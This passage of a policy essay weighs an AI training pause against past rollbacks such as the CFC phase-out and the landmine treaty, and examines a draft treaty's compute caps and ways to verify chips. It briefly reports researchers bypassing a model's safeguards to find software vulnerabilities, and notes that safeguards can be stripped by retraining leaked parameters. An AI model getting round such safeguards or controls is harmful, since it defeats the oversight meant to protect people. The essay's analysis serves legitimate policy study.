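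Adding these sums together would count the same dollars more than once, because AI companies pay cloud providers, which buy chips from Nvidia. Spending is also a cost, and reflects investors' hopes rather than actual gains. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier.

Even after these discounts, critics are right that no one in Heninger's cases gave up a business as large and fast-growing as AI, with owners who could calculate their losses. The money AI companies have already spent gives them another reason to resist restrictions, although a ban on training stronger models would not make their data centres worthless, since the same chips can run existing models for customers.

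### What a pause would actually cost

Revenue is a poor measure of what society would lose. Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 a month for an AI system that saves it $5,000 of work. The developer's revenue is $1,000, but the benefit to society is closer to $5,000, minus the cost of running the system and any harm to outsiders. If a new model would save the firm $5,500, forgoing it would cost society $500 a month, because the firm could keep using the old one.

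Heninger's estimates measure a technology's gain over the alternative. He valued nuclear power by the $20 it might save over coal, rather than the price of the electricity, and challenge trials by the months they might save, rather than everything vaccines did. An equivalent estimate for a pause in AI would start with the gain from the next models over the present ones. Nobody knows how large that gain would be. It could be modest, or it could include cures for major diseases and much of the automation that Barnett and colleagues expect.

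The calculation is different for the developer. If a rival releases a better model, the law firm may switch, and the developer loses the whole $1,000. The next model can therefore be worth more to a company than to society, because part of the company's gain is business taken from rivals.

The gap is wider when the technology is dangerous. If an action brings a gain *G* and has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, and it outweighs the gain once *p* is greater than *G* ÷ *L*. In an invented example, a company can train a model that would earn it $50 billion and bring everyone else another $150 billion. The model might then cause a disaster costing the world $100 trillion, of which the company could lose only the $1 trillion it is worth.

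| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| Possible loss | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Risk at which expected loss equals gain | 5% | 0.2% |

If the risk is 1 per cent, the company expects to lose $10 billion and gain $50 billion, so it goes ahead. Society expects to lose $1 trillion and gain $200 billion, so it would be better off if the company stopped. Making the company legally liable for the damage would help only up to the point of bankruptcy. No sum of money fully captures the loss from human extinction, but a larger figure would only lower the risk society should accept.

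Different assumptions can reverse the disagreement. If the model would bring $10 trillion in cures and cheaper goods, society should accept a risk of up to 10 per cent, but the company, which would still earn $50 billion, should accept no more than 5 per cent. Ethics boards are in a similar position to the company when they refuse a trial that would benefit millions of strangers. A pause that forgoes the original $200 billion gains society nothing if the model is just as dangerous when the company finally trains it. To break even, the pause has to cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points.

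Competition can make a company go ahead even when it thinks the danger exceeds its own 5 per cent limit. If it expects a rival to train the same model anyway, it loses the $50 billion by stopping, without reducing the danger. If both companies have to stop, neither can take the other's customers, so each gives up less and the danger falls. A chief executive can therefore refuse to pause alone and still sincerely want a rule that makes everyone pause.

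## Ozone-depleting chemicals: removing a product already in use

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and many other products. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and within about 25 years they had eliminated nearly all of it. In most of the earlier cases, restraint kept people from getting something new, but here governments phased out a technology that was already in kitchens and cars. Critics who think AI is too widely deployed to restrain need to explain why restraint worked for CFCs.

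### From miracle gas to ozone hole

Chemists at General Motors found in 1928 that CFCs made good coolants. The gases were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and industry kept finding new uses for them. World production doubled about every five years until 1970, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Action on Ozone* (2000). In 1974, spray cans accounted for 62 per cent of American use of the two main CFCs and refrigeration for 24 per cent, according to figures in Bohm's *Controlling Refrigerant Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons*. Shortly before the American production ban took effect in the mid-1990s, more than 140 million vehicle air conditioners and 160 million home refrigerators in the country still contained CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs*.

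The stability that made CFCs useful also made them harmful. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the gases drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

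The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the scientific case for restricting CFCs then seemed to weaken. In 1979 American scientists estimated that the world would eventually lose 16.5 per cent of its ozone, but by 1983 a UNEP committee expected a loss of only 3 to 5 per cent. The European Community decided against further restrictions because of the lower figure, and manufacturers argued that nobody had hard evidence of any loss. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic loss.

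### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The Protocol at first required rich countries only to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Governments that might have refused a total ban in 1987 accepted one after companies had started to adapt.

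Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that this kept manufacturers from moving their factories to countries that had not signed. It also gave those countries a reason to sign, because every new member left them with fewer trading partners.

Poorer countries received extra time and money. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol* (2005) reports that a fund set up in 1991 helps members that use less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year, and that it had received about $2 billion by 2005.

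Substitutes made the cuts bearable, but many were not yet on sale in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer, had scaled back its search for alternatives around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Some users needed less time. *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout* describes how American makers of foam food packaging gave up CFCs voluntarily in 1988, when about a third of their products contained them.

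This history complicates Barnett and colleagues' argument that societies forgo a technology only when a cheap substitute exists, because the expectation of a ban helped produce the substitutes. That supports Drago's point that an alternative need not be competitive at the start. But chemists in 1987 already knew roughly which molecules might replace CFCs, whereas nobody has a comparable list of ways to get the benefits of a much more capable AI model without building one.

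Economists disagreed about the cost of banning CFCs. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put it at $2 billion a year for the United States and $6.3 billion for the world. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes most regulation, estimated $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for American cooling equipment alone. Even the top of that range averaged less than 0.2 per cent of the country's annual output. The investment that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026, much of it for AI, is equivalent to more than 2 per cent. Investment is not the same as the cost of a ban, but CFCs never mattered that much to the economy.

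The United States banned the production of CFCs but let drivers and households keep using the CFC equipment they already owned, so most machines stayed in service until they wore out or the gas became too expensive to replace.

By 2011 the members had cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012). A United Nations scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. But many of the substitutes, known as HFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases. Countries are phasing those down too under a later amendment, according to C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol*.

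### The illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, since 2010. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in Nature that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, after noticing that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than expected. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the gas because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

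In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan, and wind patterns to work out where the emissions had come from. China inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen close to their earlier level.

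Outsiders detected this violation without entering a factory, whereas nobody caught Biopreparat until an insider defected. However, the first paper appeared about six years after the increase began, and researchers could not locate the rest of the emissions because few stations were near enough to other possible sources. The method also depended on a gas that escapes from the product and has no natural source, and training an AI model releases nothing so distinctive.

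### Landmines and the return of a weapon

Armies had used anti-personnel mines for more than a century when 122 countries signed a treaty against them in Ottawa in December 1997. Members may not use, make, store or transfer these mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. For a generation, the treaty looked like another successful rollback. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor.

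The five withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty that began in 2025 took effect in December for the Baltic states, on 10 January 2026 for Finland and on 20 February for Poland. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The Polish and Baltic defence ministers had said in March 2025 that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*).

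Some of them are rearming. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to start making one million in 2028. Ukraine, still a member, announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty while it fights Russia, which the treaty does not allow. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) accuses Ukraine of making and using new mines, including types that drones can drop.

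Armies have other ways to slow an invader. The treaty permits anti-vehicle mines and charges that a soldier sets off by hand, and drones can patrol a border. The governments that left the treaty evidently did not consider these good enough. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, which suggests that they valued mines all along and gave them up when the danger seemed remote.

The threat alone did not decide the matter, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, and Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict. The treaty still has 162 members. But it had no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade measures to make leaving expensive, and Russia had never joined. Giving up CFCs, by contrast, did not make a country easier to invade if its neighbour kept them.

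An agreement to limit AI would resemble the mine treaty if governments came to see the most capable models as necessary for defence. It might hold for years until a crisis, when the members facing the greatest threat would leave. They could also rearm faster than Finland if they had kept their data centres, because they could restart training without first building a factory.

### How embedded AI is

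In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the philosopher David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a new technology but cannot foresee its harms, and that by the time the harms are clear, changing it is expensive and slow. Critics of AI restraint sometimes infer that bans work only before a technology is embedded, and they can cite the pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers, which held. The phase-out of CFCs, which were already in wide use, shows that this rule is false. Wide use does make restraint harder, though, and how much harder depends on the available substitutes and on how much of the technology rivals keep.

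AI is spreading through companies quickly but unevenly. The share of American firms using it, as measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. Large companies are further along. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

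Programming has changed most. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its products in May. The company sells Claude and counted the code itself, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary firms. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Programmers would clearly notice if the tools disappeared, though their customers might notice less.

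These figures are also about AI in general. A firm that uses AI to answer customers' emails relies on the technology but hardly at all on the latest version. It may not care which model it uses, and could switch to an older one in an afternoon.

### When deployed models were withdrawn

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it after adding privacy notices and an age check. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians used tools for bypassing such blocks more during that time. One country can therefore block a service run from abroad, but some of its residents will still reach it while it is available elsewhere.

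Users forced the next reversal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some people had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner, and their protests led the company to restore it to paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. A small group can evidently reverse a sudden withdrawal, even when the replacement is more capable, but this is harder once most users have switched to the replacement, much as the owners of CFC refrigerators did.

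Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was available only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

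The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026) quotes its objection to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

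In one respect, AI is easier to roll back than CFCs. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because customers reached it over the internet, whereas nobody could have removed the CFCs from 160 million refrigerators that quickly. An open-weight model could not be switched off this way, because its users have their own copies. The episode was also a mild test of how people respond to losing a model, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, Anthropic's other models kept working, and people expected it to return.

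According to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Washington handled OpenAI's next model differently by asking the company to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Companies that had never had GPT-5.6 did not have to repair systems that relied on it.

### Would a limit on the next generation be pre-emptive?

Advocates of restraint can use that contrast. They answer the deployment objection by proposing, as Aguirre does, to leave existing AI alone and forbid only systems that nobody has yet built. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that governments should prohibit superintelligence soon, because better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

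The reply holds for users, because they could keep the models they have. It is weaker for investors, who would fight a limit on future models much as CFC manufacturers fought limits on a product already on sale.

Existing models also need upkeep. A model trained in 2026 will lack information about the programming tools of 2029, and engineers may have to retrain it to close security holes. A ban on all new training would slowly make the products people already use worse, turning a pre-emptive ban into a rollback. A limit on capability or training compute could avoid this by allowing developers to replace old models with new ones of about the same strength.

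Delay can turn a ban on a future product into the removal of one already in use, as campaigners against autonomous weapons found. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol. AI companies release new models every few months, so customers would be using "the next generation" long before a similar treaty took effect. Negotiators would need to set a fixed level well above current models, or persuade companies to wait during the talks.

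The hardest problem is that developers can improve a model after its main training. They can give it a web browser, train it briefly on a narrow skill, let it compute for longer before answering or have many copies share a task. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much extra training compute would have brought the same gain as each technique. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the tasks they helped with, and brief retraining typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

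Suppose a treaty caps training compute and a developer already has a model trained with half the permitted amount. If the developer adds a technique worth a fivefold increase in training compute, the model performs some tasks as though it had been trained with two and a half times the limit, yet the developer has broken no rule. The estimates come from 2023 models and vary by task, so not every technique will necessarily bring such a gain, and the gains from several techniques may not multiply. But if such techniques could raise an existing model to the level of capability a treaty was meant to prevent, regulators would have to restrict how people modify and run systems they already own.

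Governments could stop producing CFCs and leave old refrigerators in use because the gas in them could only leak away. An AI model, by contrast, does not wear out, and its owner can copy it and keep making it more capable. Leaving existing models in use is therefore safe only if no one could make them capable enough to be dangerous. Before the limit took effect, developers would have to estimate how capable these models could become, while still discovering what they can already do.

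## What a ban on dangerous AI would prohibit

A government that wants to ban dangerous AI has to tell developers in advance which systems they may not build. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants work towards superintelligence to stop, tried to write such a rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is their draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They accept that neither government is worried enough to sign it yet, and they call their numbers best guesses.

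### What the draft treaty forbids and allows

The draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition, so most of the draft restricts steps that might lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning something before it exists. That protocol lets states develop and test the weapons, but Scher and colleagues want a stricter rule for superintelligence because a developer might create it by accident.

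| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) | Forbidden |
| Training a new model | Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Giving an existing model more training | More than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

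Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on chips would affect very few private individuals. Companies could keep running the models they already have. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Nobody could withdraw the open-weight ones, so the draft limits only how much more training they may receive. An international technical body could approve larger training runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

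The draft also restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general models, methods for training them outside monitored facilities, new ways of manufacturing AI chips, and designs for more efficient chips. Officials would classify each project as either prohibited or controlled, and controlled projects could continue under monitoring. Governments would promise not to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

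That boundary would be hard to apply. The transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, came from researchers working on machine translation. An official in 2017 could reasonably have classed their project as a particular application. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary here because better training methods would undermine the limit on compute.

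### One training run judged under the draft

Suppose a company wants to train a new general-purpose chatbot on 1,000 H100 chips for ten days. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use in their own estimates, each chip performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Ten days is 864,000 seconds, so the run would use:

1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 864,000 ≈ 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP

This is below the limit of 10²⁴ but above 10²², so the company needs permission. It has far more than 16 chips, so it must use a declared data centre. Before starting, it gives the technical body a compute estimate and access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either country can refuse. Once training begins, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

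If the company asked for twelve days instead of ten, the run would use slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP and the treaty would forbid it. The two extra days would be unlikely to make the chatbot dangerous. Any numerical limit is arbitrary in this way, but it lets the company and the inspectors know in advance whether a run is allowed.

The company might instead improve a model that it trained before the treaty. Its thousand chips would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training in about 28 hours. The limit rules out a major upgrade, but a smaller one might still be valuable. For a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the limit equals 1 per cent of the original compute. The brief retraining that Davidson and colleagues studied typically needed less than that. Techniques that leave the parameters unchanged, such as better prompts, would not count towards the limit.

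### Why the limit counts calculations

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Testing the finished model would be too late for their purposes, because if it were dangerous to run, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of later models. Compute is easier to limit, because a developer can calculate it beforehand and large amounts require thousands of expensive chips. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable.

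Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. In a 2025 version of his essay, he proposed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than any existing model had used and a thousand times higher than the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The treaty's limit is slightly below the compute used by strong models of 2025 such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Aguirre and Scher's group disagree about how close the danger is, and no experiment could settle the question without building the models.

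Aguirre would also limit how fast a system can run, to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, because a training limit alone misses systems that get better answers by calculating for longer. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 used between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a reasoning test, where a competent person can solve a puzzle in under two minutes. A speed limit would still allow such a system to reach an answer, but would keep it from thinking much faster than people do.

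Compute is a poor guide to the danger of narrow systems. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained with roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute and a fiftieth of the level at which the draft would require even a report. AlphaFold is useful to scientists, but a model of the same size that specialised in viruses might be dangerous. Aguirre suggests stricter rules for an expert virology system, even if it is narrow and takes no actions of its own.

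### How better algorithms move the limit

How quickly a fixed limit would loosen depends on how fast researchers learn to train equally good models with fewer calculations. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, uses the same estimate of this progress as the draft treaty. In 2024 Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That range makes a large difference to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP:

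| Compute needed halves every | Fall in compute needed each year | After three years, a run at the limit matches a run today of | Time until the limit allows ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.4 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.2 years |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.9 years |

Aguirre cites a separate estimate that the compute needed for image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, close to the middle row. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both figures describe past progress. Ho and colleagues published theirs before companies began selling models that reason at length before answering, and they measured how well models predict text. The compute needed for dangerous abilities may therefore fall at a different rate. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow this progress by leaving researchers less compute for experiments,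 but he also warns that AI systems doing AI research could speed it up.

Some of the progress comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress. Regulators could lower the limit on a schedule to offset average progress, but they would have little warning of the next jump. Scher and colleagues also worry about kinds of AI that do not rely on today's methods and might need far less compute.

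At the middle rate of algorithmic progress, a training run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in about four and a half years. Sixteen H100s, which anyone could own without monitoring, can do that much in a week. This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as large training runs. If progress continued, regulators would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues think this may be impossible, and would be wrong even if it were possible.

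Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful that limiting compute would work even if algorithms keep improving. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, especially if it planned from the start to tighten the limit. But he considers secret research much harder to detect than a data centre, and calls this a serious and potentially fatal obstacle to a pause lasting decades.

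### One model, many uses

In 1975 biologists could list the most dangerous experiments and carry on with the rest. Dangerous skills are harder to isolate in a general AI model, which acquires many skills at once from training on an enormous range of text. Aguirre points out that GPT-4 developed abilities its trainers neither predicted nor intended. Some dangerous skills can hardly be separated from useful ones even in principle, since a model that can find security flaws for a programmer to fix can also find them for an attacker.

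Releases in 2026 show how closely these skills are connected. In its February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, OpenAI said that as a precaution it was treating the launch as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. In September it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra, a general model, had reached the next level, "Critical". The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

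Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 likewise share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Anthropic's June 2026 system card says that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though the company judged that it had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Customers used the same underlying model to write software even as it raised concerns about weapons and hacking.

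The companies made these assessments themselves, using thresholds they had written. They may have exaggerated the danger to advertise their products or out of caution. But a company that calls its own model dangerous also invites regulation. The assessments are good evidence that a ban on models capable of serious hacking would also remove some of the best programming tools.

### Can dangerous AI be separated?

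The same releases also support the opposite view. Most Fable 5 users got a programming assistant that didn't provide the help Anthropic reserved for its partners. If safeguards and vetted access work, governments could forbid dangerous uses and still let everyone use the model.

Safeguards are imperfect, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5, and they control only what outsiders can do. Aguirre notes that anyone who obtains a model's parameters can remove its safeguards with further training. A filter on customers' requests also would not help if the developer misused the model or lost control of it. Restricting access is therefore a reasonable response to the fear that criminals will use chatbots, but it does not address the fear of superintelligence.

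For the second group, Aguirre proposes keeping systems that lack at least one of three properties: high autonomy, great generality and high capability. He calls these systems "Tool AI" and thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine all three. A self-driving car acts alone but does only one job. A personal assistant can be general and act alone if its abilities are modest, and an "oracle" can answer hard questions on any subject if it takes no actions. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm even if they were not at fault, and some executives could face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this stricter liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it.

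He hopes the world would lose "surprisingly little", partly because narrow models already outperform people at particular tasks. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth. He concedes that cures for some diseases would take longer, which he considers a real loss.

Aguirre also concedes that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and that a general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. An oracle that can write a good plan becomes an agent once someone writes a program that carries out each step and requests the next one. A customer could do that without the developer's help, so how a developer classifies its product would not determine how people use it. Aguirre suggests, among other things, training models that plan badly. Such models would be safer but worth less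 to a business that wants help with a long project.

Carlsmith agrees that less autonomous systems might provide many of the same benefits, but he guesses that the trade-offs "will bite harder" than Aguirre hopes. He does not estimate the loss. The large companies in McKinsey's 2026 survey were expanding their use of agents, which gives his guess some support because agents are useful for their autonomy. Aguirre's rules would still allow weak agents, so the loss depends on how much more companies would gain from strong ones.

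How much that loss matters depends partly on how long people would have to wait. Carlsmith notes that about 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would benefit people now alive only if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point. A much smaller cut would be enough to improve humanity's chances of survival, because he assumes that other disasters threaten it with a yearly risk of only 0.1 per cent. He thinks the first few years of a pause would easily achieve either cut. Good tools would prevent some of the deaths that a delay would otherwise cause, so they can strengthen the case for a pause even if they fall well short of what a superintelligence could do.

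### Act, purpose or quantity

The bans on human cloning forbid a specific act, transferring a cloned embryo to a womb. A few acts in AI development are nearly as easy to identify. Publishing a model's parameters is one, since everyone can see it, so a government could forbid it for the most capable models. But a dangerous training run starts with much the same commands as a harmless one. A ban on specific acts could therefore keep a dangerous model from spreading, but it would do little to stop a developer from building one.

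The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits work based on its purpose, which suits weapons because someone has to intend the harm. But a company might build a superintelligence to cure cancer and still lose control of it, so its good intentions would not prevent harm. A purpose test would be more useful for narrow systems, such as a small model trained to design viruses. It would still be hard to apply, as it already is in biology, because vaccine researchers might want a very similar model.

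Arms control treaties have long set limits on quantity. Scher and colleagues point to the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and the 1922 naval treaty that limited the size of warships. Kilotons measure the explosion itself, so a better bomb design could not make a legal test exceed the cap. FLOP measure the computation that goes into a model, and a better algorithm can produce a more capable model from the same amount. The naval treaty is the closer parallel because it capped a ship's weight, and designers then worked to fit more fighting power into the permitted tonnage.

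For general models, a limit on compute is still the most usable of the three, because it is the only one that a developer and an inspector can both apply before training starts and reach the same result. Governments could also ban publishing the parameters of the most capable models and apply a purpose test to narrow biological ones. They would have to keep the compute limit up to date. The draft provides for testing models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would help officials notice when a legal amount of compute had begun to produce dangerous abilities. The head of the technical body could then lower the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either government could therefore keep an outdated limit in place by withholding approval.

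## Checking a limit on AI, and how many actors it must bind

A cap on training compute gives developers and inspectors the same numerical limit, but inspectors still have to locate the computers. To verify that its rivals were keeping to a cap, a government would need to know who makes AI chips, where the chips end up, what they are computing, and whether researchers were finding ways to use fewer chips.

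### Finding the chips

Chip factories are the easiest place to look because there are so few. Scher and colleagues reported in 2025 that Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, probably at only two or three plants. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory these chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could log each AI chip as it left the factory and follow it to its buyer. An AI chip's large memory and circuits for multiplying matrices would distinguish it from a phone chip. A 1987 missile treaty set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving each other's former missile factories. China is developing its own chip industry, so inspectors would need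 access there as well.

Factory checks miss the chips that companies have already bought. The draft treaty therefore gives each member 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared sites and to register the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. Members would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. These steps require no new technology, but they depend on governments filling in the register honestly.

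Outsiders can find a large undeclared data centre by its size and its demand for power. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. These are informed guesses, since no inspector has tried. They matter because a stricter cap makes inspectors look for smaller sites. On the assumptions in the draft, one H100 performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days, which gives these figures:

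| Cap on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 30 days | Could outsiders find them? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft treaty) | 390 | Doubtful |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | Perhaps |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 39,000 | Probably |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's proposal) | 390,000 | Almost certainly |

Including cooling, 390 H100s would draw roughly half a megawatt. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. A strict cap leaves a wider margin of safety, but a government would have to rely more on sales records, police work and informers to enforce it.

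The draft has a larger gap for existing models, because sixteen unmonitored H100s would reach its limit on further training in about 73 days. Scher and colleagues say regulators might have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters to eight chips, but that would only double the time.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

A data centre that answers customers' questions looks much like one training a new model. Inspectors could install cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also require slow cables between the chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still let finished models run. A better method of training across distant sites would defeat this check, which is one reason the draft bans research on such methods.

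Another check is for the operator to declare what each group of chips has computed, and for inspectors to repeat a sample of the work on other machines and compare the results. The inspectors would need the model and the data, which are what companies and governments most want to protect.

The most convenient check would be a tamper-resistant monitor on the chip itself that could report from a distance, but no version yet exists that rival states could trust. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that engineers would need two to five years to build one that could withstand a capable government trying to cheat in secret. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and left the estimate unchanged. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to show which country a chip was in, but customers would choose whether to install it, and a chip's location does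 not show what it is computing. For now, a strict agreement would need inspectors on site, and the draft requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check.

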